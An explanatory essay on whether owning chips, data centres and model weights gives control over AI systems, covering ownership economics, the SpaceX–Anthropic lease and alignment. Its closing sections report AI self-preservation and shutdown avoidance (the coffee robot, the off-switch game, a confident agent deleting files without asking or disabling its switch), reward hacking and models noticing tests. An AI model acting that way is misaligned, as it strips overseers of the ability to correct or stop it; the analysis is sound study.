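# Does Owning AI Infrastructure Give Control over AI Systems?

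## What can be owned, and what it means to control an AI system

AI infrastructure consists of the chips, data centres, electricity and cloud services that companies use to train and run AI models. Much of the argument about it concerns whether owning the machines lets a company or state decide what the AI systems on them do. The answer depends partly on which piece of a system someone owns, since different pieces often have different owners. It also depends on what "control" means. For example, the power to switch a system off differs from the power to determine how it answers a question.

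### The layers and their owners

The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats a working AI system as the end of a production chain. Mines and refineries supply minerals, power stations supply electricity, and chip makers supply processors. Computing power, data and algorithms produce a trained model, and more computing power serves it to users. Each step is a market with its own firms. The parts of this chain that matter most for control are the chips, the data centre, the model's weights and the service through which people access the model.

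The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once. A buyer owns them like any other equipment, but they do little on their own. Vipra and Myers West, in *Computational Power and AI*, describe computing power as a stack that also includes the software that makes specialised chips usable, the tools for managing data, and the cabling, servers and cooling that let thousands of chips work together. When they wrote, in 2023, scarcity had made a handful of firms dominant: Nvidia, which designs the chips; the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes them; and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

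A data centre's owner can use the machines itself or rent them out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the entire capacity of a SpaceX data centre in 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A model's host is the organisation whose computers it runs on, and its developer is the organisation that trained it. The host and developer may be different organisations.

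Weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up the model itself. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model on suitable computers. Weights are an odd sort of property because, unlike chips, they can be copied cheaply without giving up the original. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

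Most people never handle weights but use a service, such as an app, a website or a connection through which other companies' programs send requests. The same assessment distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Whoever operates the service can close accounts, filter requests and replace one model with another.

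In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 companies, agencies and other bodies connected through these layers. The map leaves out private deals, so the real network is presumably denser. They also found it misleading to describe the network as a simple chain, because one firm often fills several roles. A cloud company may rent out computers, train its own models and sell applications, so it can be both a supplier and a customer of the same firm.

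Apple's assistant Siri is a current example of a system whose layers belong to different companies. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple reported in June that the resulting family has five models. Four run on Apple's own chips, while the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles the most demanding requests and runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud. Apple released the new Siri to the public on September 14 (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

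For Siri's hardest requests, Nvidia designed the chips, Google hosts the machines, and Apple supplies the service and the model, which it built with Google's help. Apple nonetheless claims "complete control" over the software on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a cryptographic mechanism for this control. Apple devices accept only software that carries Apple's approval, and the design is meant to deny everyone, including Google, privileged access while the system is running. If it works as Apple describes, Google cannot quietly substitute its own software or read what users ask, though it could still turn its machines off.

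### How a model gets its behaviour

People write the instructions in an ordinary computer program, so a programmer who dislikes what the program does can look for the responsible line and change it. AI models like those behind Siri or ChatGPT have no such line, because their behaviour comes from training on data, in stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model has to predict the next piece of a text, and whenever it gets one wrong, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, which are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but has no settled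 way of responding to people.

Post-training shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards some and penalises others, which makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics, from an automatic check of the result.

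The last of these is the system prompt, standing written instructions that the model receives before any user's request. It might tell the model to be brief, or to discuss only a company's products. The prompt doesn't change the weights, and whoever runs the model can rewrite it in minutes. How closely the model follows it again depends on training.

Developers therefore choose the data, the examples and the rewards, but they do not fully foresee the behaviour that results. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a small case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, which nobody had asked for. The company eventually traced most of the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. During post-training, a reward intended to encourage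 a playful, nerdy style had also favoured answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same rate in answers produced without them. This was probably partly because some of the model's own outputs went back into later training data. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures, and it published a command that let users remove the instruction.

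Training can also improve a model's conduct in situations the training didn't cover. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. Its rate of misconduct then fell to zero in a different kind of test, where it had to use software tools to act on a dilemma itself. The result is encouraging, but it too surprised the researchers.

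An owner cannot currently inspect a model's weights and see what the model will do. The weights are a vast collection of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "mention goblins", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood". People instead test a model by giving it many sample requests and looking at the answers. Test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use. The same report notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss the behavior it is meant to detect.

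### Control over access, use and behaviour

Control over access is the power to decide whether, where and for whom a system runs, including the power to stop it. Several organisations can share this control. In the Siri example, Google can halt the part of the service that runs on its machines by shutting them down, and Apple can halt it by withdrawing its approval from the software or by no longer sending requests.

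Control over use is the power to decide which tasks a system performs. An organisation may hold it in practice, because it has direct access to the running system, or on paper, through a contract that restricts somebody else. Control on paper can be much weaker than control in practice. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which the US defence department used Claude. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited certain tasks, but the company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see what the department was doing with the model.

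Control over behaviour is the power to determine what a system does while it is running. It is easy to confuse with control over use. If a manager tells a system to summarise a contract, the choice of task is use. Behaviour includes whether the summary is accurate, whether it omits an awkward clause, and whether the system refuses or does something nobody requested. The developer has the most influence over behaviour, through post-training, but exerts it before deployment. According to the same court order, a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model on the department's systems. To change such a model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one to replace it.

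A bank that wants help with customer complaints might download an open-weight model and install it on computers in its own building. In the vocabulary of *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025), the bank would be both the user of the infrastructure and its host. The model's developer would be another company, perhaps in another country, with no connection to the bank's machines.

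The bank controls access to its own copy of the model. It decides which employees may use the system and can switch it off at any time, and the developer can neither recall the model nor cut the bank off. The bank still needs electricity, and it does not control the many other copies. If the bank had rented the same model through a cloud service, the operator could have cut off its access.

The bank also controls what the model is used for, and can allow it for complaints but not for loan decisions. A licence may forbid some purposes, but that is only a contractual limit, like the one Anthropic had with the defence department. The bank's harder problem is likely to be its own staff, who may give the system tasks that management never approved. It can deal with that through passwords, logs and office rules.

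The bank has the least control over the model's behaviour. Suppose the draft letters are polite and clear, but about one in fifty promises a refund the customer is not due. The bank never chose this, and quite possibly the developer did not either. Reading the weights will not reveal the cause. The easiest response is to add a line to the system prompt forbidding such promises, which will probably reduce them. With more effort, the bank can install a filter that holds back any letter containing the word "refund" until an employee has read it. Fine-tuning the model on corrected letters takes the most effort, and the bank can do it because it has the weights. Even this need not be a huge undertaking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they had generated with a stronger model.

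Each of these steps gives the bank more influence over the model, but none makes it certain what the model will do. Fine-tuning is training, and the model can learn something unintended from a reward or a batch of examples, as OpenAI discovered with its goblins. The bank would have to test the altered model on a large number of letters, then keep checking real ones. It could in principle train its own model from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. The bank would then own every number in the model but, like OpenAI, would still have to find out by experiment what the model does.

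### Alignment, and aligned to whom

Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour follows the intentions or values that somebody meant it to follow. Developers work on it mainly during training. The California court described Anthropic's alignment techniques as ways to make Claude "more reliably follow human values and intentions", and noted that models like Claude can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them.

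An AI system can fail to follow anyone's intentions. ChatGPT's goblins are an example, since neither OpenAI nor, usually, the user wanted them. The bank's unwarranted refunds are the same kind of failure.

A separate question is whose intentions the system follows. "Human values" leaves this open, because humans want different things. Anthropic has published an answer for Claude. *Claude's constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and Anthropic uses it in training. A model can be well aligned with its developer's intentions and still fail to do what the organisation running it wants. If the developer of the bank's model had trained it never to comment on a customer's legal position, it might decline to draft the letters the bank needs, even though it was working as the developer intended. The customer's interests may differ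 from both the developer's and the bank's.

Control over an AI system's behaviour depends on whose intentions the system reliably follows. If it follows its host's, the host has that control. If it follows the developer's instead, the developer has some influence over what happens on machines that it does not own and cannot reach. If the system follows nobody's intentions, nobody controls its behaviour, even if many people can switch it off.

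There are two competing views of what gives someone control over frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. One is that whoever builds and owns the chips, data centres and models controls the systems that run on them. The other is that control depends on alignment with the owner, meaning whether the system behaves as its owner intends.

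## The argument that owners control their systems

Every AI system runs on computers that somebody owns, and the owner can switch it off or refuse to run it. People who think ownership gives control start from this fact and argue that an owner who can shut a system down can also set terms for everyone who depends on it. The owner may also have to accept terms from a government, which can use the police to enforce them.

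### Computers that someone can find and switch off

In February 2024, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes explained why computing power, or "compute", gives governments leverage over AI (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compares compute with the other inputs to a model: data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and while one company is using its computing power, nobody else can.

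They listed four useful properties of compute, beginning with detectability. An AI supercomputer of the time contained tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households. It needed a building the size of several football fields, large cooling systems and many permits. A company would struggle to hide such a facility, although it might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site.

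Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. Hackers may get in, but the owner can remove their access after noticing them.

The researchers used "quantifiability" to mean that an inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory. A government can therefore write numerical rules for chips, which is much harder to do for the talent of a company's engineers.

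Finally, a few firms dominated the supply chain. TSMC relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government with influence over one of these firms could affect AI developers everywhere.

Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see who was building advanced AI, to steer computing power towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. For example, if investigators traced a harmful output to a model, a regulator could ask the company hosting that model to shut it down immediately. Authorities already do something similar with servers that host illegal drug markets.

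The same researchers rated finished models much lower than compute on detectability and quantifiability. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but a single copy might run on a few dozen chips, and a thief could run one in secret. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside. To find out, its owner would have to monitor customers' work and report it, which raises privacy problems. Owning the hardware therefore gives the most control over training and over services with millions of users, and the least over a single stolen or downloaded copy.

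The largest sites have become easier to find since 2024. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips, which they estimated would draw more than 25 megawatts. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has about eleven times as many chips and twelve times the power.

AI developers have become somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia. A developer can therefore choose among more chip designers, but not necessarily more manufacturers, since most designers do not make their own chips.

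Chips can still be counted, but someone needs the authority to count them, and the American government has also given up one of its ways of doing so. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and their total computing power, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Sastry and colleagues warned that compute would become harder to detect if developers learned to spread training across many data centres or to use lower-quality chips. But SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg investigation that *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. This is a reason to doubt that large sites will soon stop mattering, though one company's trouble doesn't show that spreading training across sites will fail.

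The physical lever gives its holder control over access. To get anything more out of it, an owner has to bargain.

### What the contract leaves open

Most AI companies rent at least some of their computers, so the owner's power depends partly on a contract, and no contract covers everything that might happen. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) based an economic theory of ownership on this limitation. They distinguished specific rights, which a contract assigns explicitly, from residual rights of control, which cover every use of an asset that the contract doesn't mention. They defined the owner of an asset as whoever holds the residual rights.

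Their example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more copies, but the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to print them. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* lists prior contracts, custom and law as limits on the owner's freedom.

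The publisher will probably get the extra copies anyway, at a price. Suppose they are worth $100,000 to the publisher and cost the printer $40,000 to produce. If the two split the $60,000 gain equally, the publisher pays $70,000. Now suppose the publisher owns the press and could hire someone else to operate it for $45,000. The original printer can hardly ask for more than that. The same books get printed in both cases, but each party gets a larger share of the gain when it owns the press.

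Grossman and Hart's model has two firms, each with a manager, and two dates. At the first date the managers sign a contract, and soon afterwards each makes an investment, *a*₁ or *a*₂, that suits the relationship. At the second date somebody has to decide how to use each firm's assets. These decisions are *q*₁ and *q*₂, and manager *i* receives the benefit

*B*ᵢ[*a*ᵢ, φᵢ(*q*₁, *q*₂)],

where φᵢ stands for the combined effect of both decisions on that manager. The decisions are too complicated to describe in advance, so the contract can only settle who owns what. The owner of firm *i*'s assets then chooses *q*ᵢ.

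The managers can renegotiate at the second date, when they know what the choices are. Because renegotiation costs nothing in the model and both have the same information, they always agree on the decisions that produce the largest total benefit, given what they have already invested. Ownership affects how they divide that benefit. A manager who expects to lose much of the gain in bargaining has less reason to invest beforehand, so Grossman and Hart thought that one firm buying another could do harm as well as good.

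For AI, this means that a developer who rents computers should be wary of building anything that works only on one provider's machines, and that the provider has some power over matters the contract doesn't mention. It leaves open how much owning the infrastructure helps, compared with owning the developer.

Hart and Moore (1990) argue in *Property rights and the nature of the firm* that a firm's owner can dismiss some of its workers and keep the rest, along with the firm's assets. An outside customer who dislikes one worker can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Similarly, an owner of Anthropic could replace the people in charge of Claude's post-training and keep the weights, while a landlord who disliked Claude's behaviour could only stop renting to Anthropic.

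The theory assumes that an owner with the right to make a decision can carry it out. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control". The assumption is reasonable for a printing press, which prints whatever pages are set on it. It is less obviously true of a trained model, whose owner has the right to change its behaviour but may not know how.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Knowledge can give a subordinate real authority even when everyone in an organisation follows orders. A boss who knows little about a problem will often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate suggests, because the boss has no good reason to use the right to overrule it.

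In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some so bad that a person who can't tell the projects apart would rather do nothing. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The boss chooses if she knows what the projects are worth, and accepts the subordinate's proposal if only he knows. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

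Suppose the boss has all the formal authority but only a 20% chance of being informed, while the subordinate has a 90% chance. Then the boss makes the choice 20% of the time, the subordinate makes it 72% of the time, and neither knows enough to act the remaining 8% of the time.

This works better for the boss when the two are more likely to want the same project, a probability Aghion and Tirole call α. If the boss's favourite project is worth *B*, the boss can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of investigating. With *B* at 100 and the probabilities above, the formula gives about 85 when α is 0.9 and about 42 when it is 0.3. The boss can investigate more, but the subordinate then expects to be overruled more often and puts in less effort.

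A data centre's owner similarly has formal authority over the machines, but the developer renting them knows far more about the model, such as what went into its training and how it did in tests. The owner can monitor electricity use and network traffic, but can learn little from them about whether the model gives honest answers. Aghion and Tirole's argument weakens the case that owners control their systems but doesn't overturn it, because the owner can still say no to the developer.

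### The Colossus lease

In May 2026, SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. SpaceX is Elon Musk's rocket company and also develops the Grok models, which compete with Claude. Musk's AI company xAI had built Colossus 1 to train Grok but had since moved that training to the newer, larger Colossus 2. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The added capacity let Anthropic double one of the main usage limits for paying users of its coding tool, Claude Code, on the day of the announcement.

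SpaceX had to disclose the price of its computing deal with Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). About a week later, Musk described a much shorter commitment, a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. His reason was that SpaceX might want the machines back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

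The two companies have since changed the terms. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the documents the two companies filed with the US securities regulator.

| 2026 | Source of the terms | Payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's public filing | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May | Musk's posts on X | Not stated | 180-day lease, 90 days' notice |
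| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after an initial three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Musk's 180 days fit the June prospectus if they combine the three initial months with the 90 days of notice. The Next Web instead read them as a 180-day minimum followed by the notice period. Under either reading, SpaceX could have taken back its machines within a year of signing the deal, which newspapers had described as lasting three years.

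By June the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs, some of them in Colossus 2. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in October, neither company can give notice yet. Either company can end one of the two agreements in about April 2027 at the earliest, and the other around the end of May.

Musk wrote on X that SpaceX also reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) and remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. The contract may not contain this right. The terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the two companies' filings don't include it, and SpaceX argued to the regulator that it did not have to file the agreements themselves. If the right exists, it matters most before January 2027, because after that SpaceX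 can give notice without a reason.

SpaceX can also cut the power today, whatever the lease allows. This would breach the contract, unless an undisclosed term allows it, and SpaceX would lose a very large customer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, that SpaceX earns more than half of its money by renting computing power to those two companies. SpaceX says it could easily rent the capacity to someone else because there is a shortage. It may well be right, in which case it doesn't depend on this particular tenant, though it still needs tenants.

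Anthropic has other places to run Claude. When it announced the lease, it also listed an agreement with Amazon that would supply nearly one gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026, about three times the power of Colossus 1. A deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom covers another five gigawatts, starting in 2027. Microsoft is to provide $30 billion of cloud computing.

Anthropic has also spent years building software that distributes its work among different suppliers' chips, as Forlini reports. Grossman and Hart's theory predicts this kind of investment from a company that worries about the owner of the infrastructure it rents, because the investment makes any one owner easier to replace.

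Still, losing SpaceX would hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid it almost exactly that short-term amount in the same quarter. Neither company's filing connects the two sums. If they are mostly the same money, SpaceX supplied about half of Anthropic's computing power by cost, but a smaller share by quantity, because short-term compute is more expensive.

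Replacing that capacity quickly could be difficult. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a building. Nearly all of that money is due after September 2027, but SpaceX can give notice from January. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also risky alternatives because they compete with Anthropic and could keep scarce chips for themselves. Anthropic has warned investors of this risk and has begun leasing dedicated data centres in response.

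Anthropic can also threaten to cancel. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX capacity first, because it is expensive and easy to cancel.

If SpaceX evicted Anthropic anyway, Claude would become slower or less available, and Anthropic might have to cut its customers' usage limits or delay training a new model. But Anthropic would still have the weights, and the copies of Claude on Amazon's and Google's machines would behave as before. The lease gives SpaceX no part in Claude's training. A dishonest landlord could perhaps steal the weights from machines in its own building and retrain them. It would then have an altered copy of Claude, but Anthropic would still be running the original.

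SpaceX could gain more influence by bargaining. It might tell Anthropic to change how Claude answers some kind of question or find another data centre. Musk said that before agreeing to the lease he spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was "good for humanity", so he was already interested in the model as well as the money. If Anthropic needed the chips badly enough, it might agree to retrain Claude, and SpaceX would have influenced the behaviour of a model it does not own. Anthropic would still have to do the retraining, and SpaceX would have to find out whether it had worked.

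### The state behind the owner

The US government can coerce both SpaceX and Anthropic. Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership allows for this. Under it, an owner has all the rights to use a machine except those that it has given away or that the government or somebody else has "taken by force".

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, based his argument in *Anthropic and Alignment* on force. He wrote it in March 2026, after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. He began with international law, which he considers "fake" because nobody has the power to enforce it against a strong state. He thinks relations between states depend on the ability to coerce others, and that AI companies should expect their own governments to reason the same way.

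Thompson's main evidence is an analogy by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy it. He concludes that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, the United States will not tolerate an independent power built on it. Unless Anthropic leaves the final decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, he argues, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

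Thompson says he does not want Anthropic destroyed. He agrees that elected leaders should make such decisions, but his main argument is a separate prediction about what people with weapons will do. He accepts that today's models do not rival the US military, so his argument depends on how powerful AI becomes and whether a government would notice in time.

If Thompson is right, ownership gives control only for as long as the state permits. That weakens the position of a company that relies on its property rights, but it fits the broader claim that control comes from power over physical things and the people in charge of them. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and their owners have other business to protect. Thompson points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all host Anthropic's models and all have military contracts. A government that could forbid its contractors to deal with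 Anthropic would not need to act against Anthropic directly. He adds that American law does not appear to allow this.

The argument has weaknesses. A government that destroys an AI company also loses the company's future models, which it may badly want. Removing the chief executive is closer to the selective dismissal that Hart and Moore describe. The state would keep the weights and, provided they stayed, most of the staff, but the new management would have as much technical difficulty as the old in getting the models to do what it wanted. Coercing one company also does little about the others. Thompson himself argues that the incentives to build more models are massive, and he favours open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

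Most governments have fewer AI companies to coerce than the American government does. Politicians often speak of "compute sovereignty". In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) proposed three levels of it: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They examined nine leading cloud providers, which together have about 70% of the world market.

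If an American company owned a data centre in Kenya that ran on American chips, the Kenyan government could shut it down but could not make anyone keep it running. Kenya could tax the data centre, inspect it or cut its electricity. The US government could press the company to withdraw the service. It could also demand data from the company, since both the United States and China have laws that reach data their companies store abroad. If the chips wore out, Kenya would need a foreign supplier to replace them.

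Many countries have no data centres for AI. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 132 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) with AI chips in 33 countries, of which only 24 had the equipment for training. Deloitte, citing research from the Oxford Internet Institute, puts the number of countries at 34 and adds that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute. It predicts that the remaining 10% will probably double by 2030, as governments pay for their own computing capacity.

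Colossus 1 is on American soil, belongs to an American company and uses chips designed by another American company, so the United States is sovereign over it at all three levels. None of these levels depends on who trained the models that run on the machines. A country could own its data centres and make its own chips but still run models from abroad.

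## The argument that control depends on alignment

People use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, because they do not want to supervise every step. An owner who isn't watching has to rely on the agent to do what the owner would have wanted. On this view, an owner controls a capable agent only if it acts as the owner intends, and buying more computers does not make it do so.

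The claim that control requires alignment is probably too strong. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call alignment with the developer "sufficient but not necessary for control", because good enough safety measures might contain a system with the wrong goals. But these measures work only if someone knows what to guard against. For example, the bank that holds back letters containing the word "refund" is protected only from a fault it has already noticed.

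### Instructions have gaps

Instructions to an AI system have gaps, much as a contract between a publisher and a printer can fail to mention a second print run. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, used the economics of contracts to explain why. They considered systems that learn from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. They thought designers could hardly ever write a perfect reward function, which would be like a contract that covered everything that could happen.

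OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to score highly in a way its designers hadn't thought of, by circling the targets that gave points and never finishing the race.

Other gaps remain even when designers see them, because covering every case may be impractical or nobody may know how to score what the designers want. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but scoring how well it accommodates other drivers is hard. Rewarding speed more strongly may make the car less considerate. Economists found the same problem with paying teachers according to their pupils' test results, which encourages teachers to neglect whatever the tests don't measure. A fixed salary can work better, and for similar reasons a designer may do better to leave out a reward that would be easy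 to include.

Contracts between people have just as many gaps, yet they usually work. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around one that is in the way, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Law and custom have in effect added a term against breaking things. If a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, its reward has no such term, and it will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route.

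The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but that would be wrong in some situations. If the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will hurt their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that a fixed list of values would never be enough. An AI system would have to learn to predict what the people around it would condemn, and treat that condemnation as a penalty.

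AI has made much more progress on the first of these tasks than on the second. Most current language models could explain why a worker should avoid the vase, but it is less certain that they act on that knowledge when their training has rewarded something else. ChatGPT, for example, could presumably have explained that an answer about spreadsheets doesn't need to mention a goblin.

Unlike an employee, who has private interests from the start, an AI system gets its goals from training, so in principle it has the same goals as its owner. But if training has produced a slightly different goal, the two can end up working against each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that a sufficiently capable system might even try to keep its owner from changing its goal. They also applied Aghion and Tirole's distinction between the right to decide and effective control. An owner needs information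 to use an off switch well, and much of it may have to come from the system, which has less reason to share it if it expects the owner to interfere.

### The off-switch game

An AI system does not need a survival instinct to resist being turned off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to protect itself, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

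Russell and three colleagues looked for a kind of agent that would leave its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. It is trying to do what is best for the human but doesn't know *U*, only how likely the different values are. It has three options:

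- It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which gives the human *U*.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either allows the action, which gives *U*, or switches the robot off, which gives 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also gives 0.

Suppose the human knows *U* and always decides correctly. The human will allow the action when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative, so the robot can expect waiting to be worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average weighted by probability. If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is to act when the average value of *U* is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from waiting is

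Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

For example, suppose an AI agent is about to delete a company's old customer files. It estimates a 60% chance that deleting them is worth +10 to the company, because it saves on storage, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, because somebody still needs the files. Deleting them without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks first, the company will allow the deletion only if it is useful, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving the decision to the company.

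Real owners make mistakes, so suppose the company makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the deletion is useful or harmful. Asking is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as deleting without asking. If the company is wrong more often than that, the agent expects to do better by deleting without asking.

The result also depends on how confident the agent is.

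| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Owner's error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the agent should ask only if it thinks it is more likely than the owner to be wrong. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking, and loses if the owner might make a mistake. In every row, the owner has the same switch and the same legal right to press it.

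Sometimes an agent ought to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident agent would treat a competent adult the same way.

They also worked out the gain when the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

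Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend strongly on how good the action is. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the interruptions were random. A robot that believes its owner's interventions are random has no reason to keep the switch working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a solution for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

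Designers can make an agent easier to correct by making it very unsure of itself, but an agent that doubts everything is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. An owner who is paying for results therefore has some reason to prefer a confident agent, even though it will be harder to correct.

The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what its owner wants. If it had one, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then make the decision itself.

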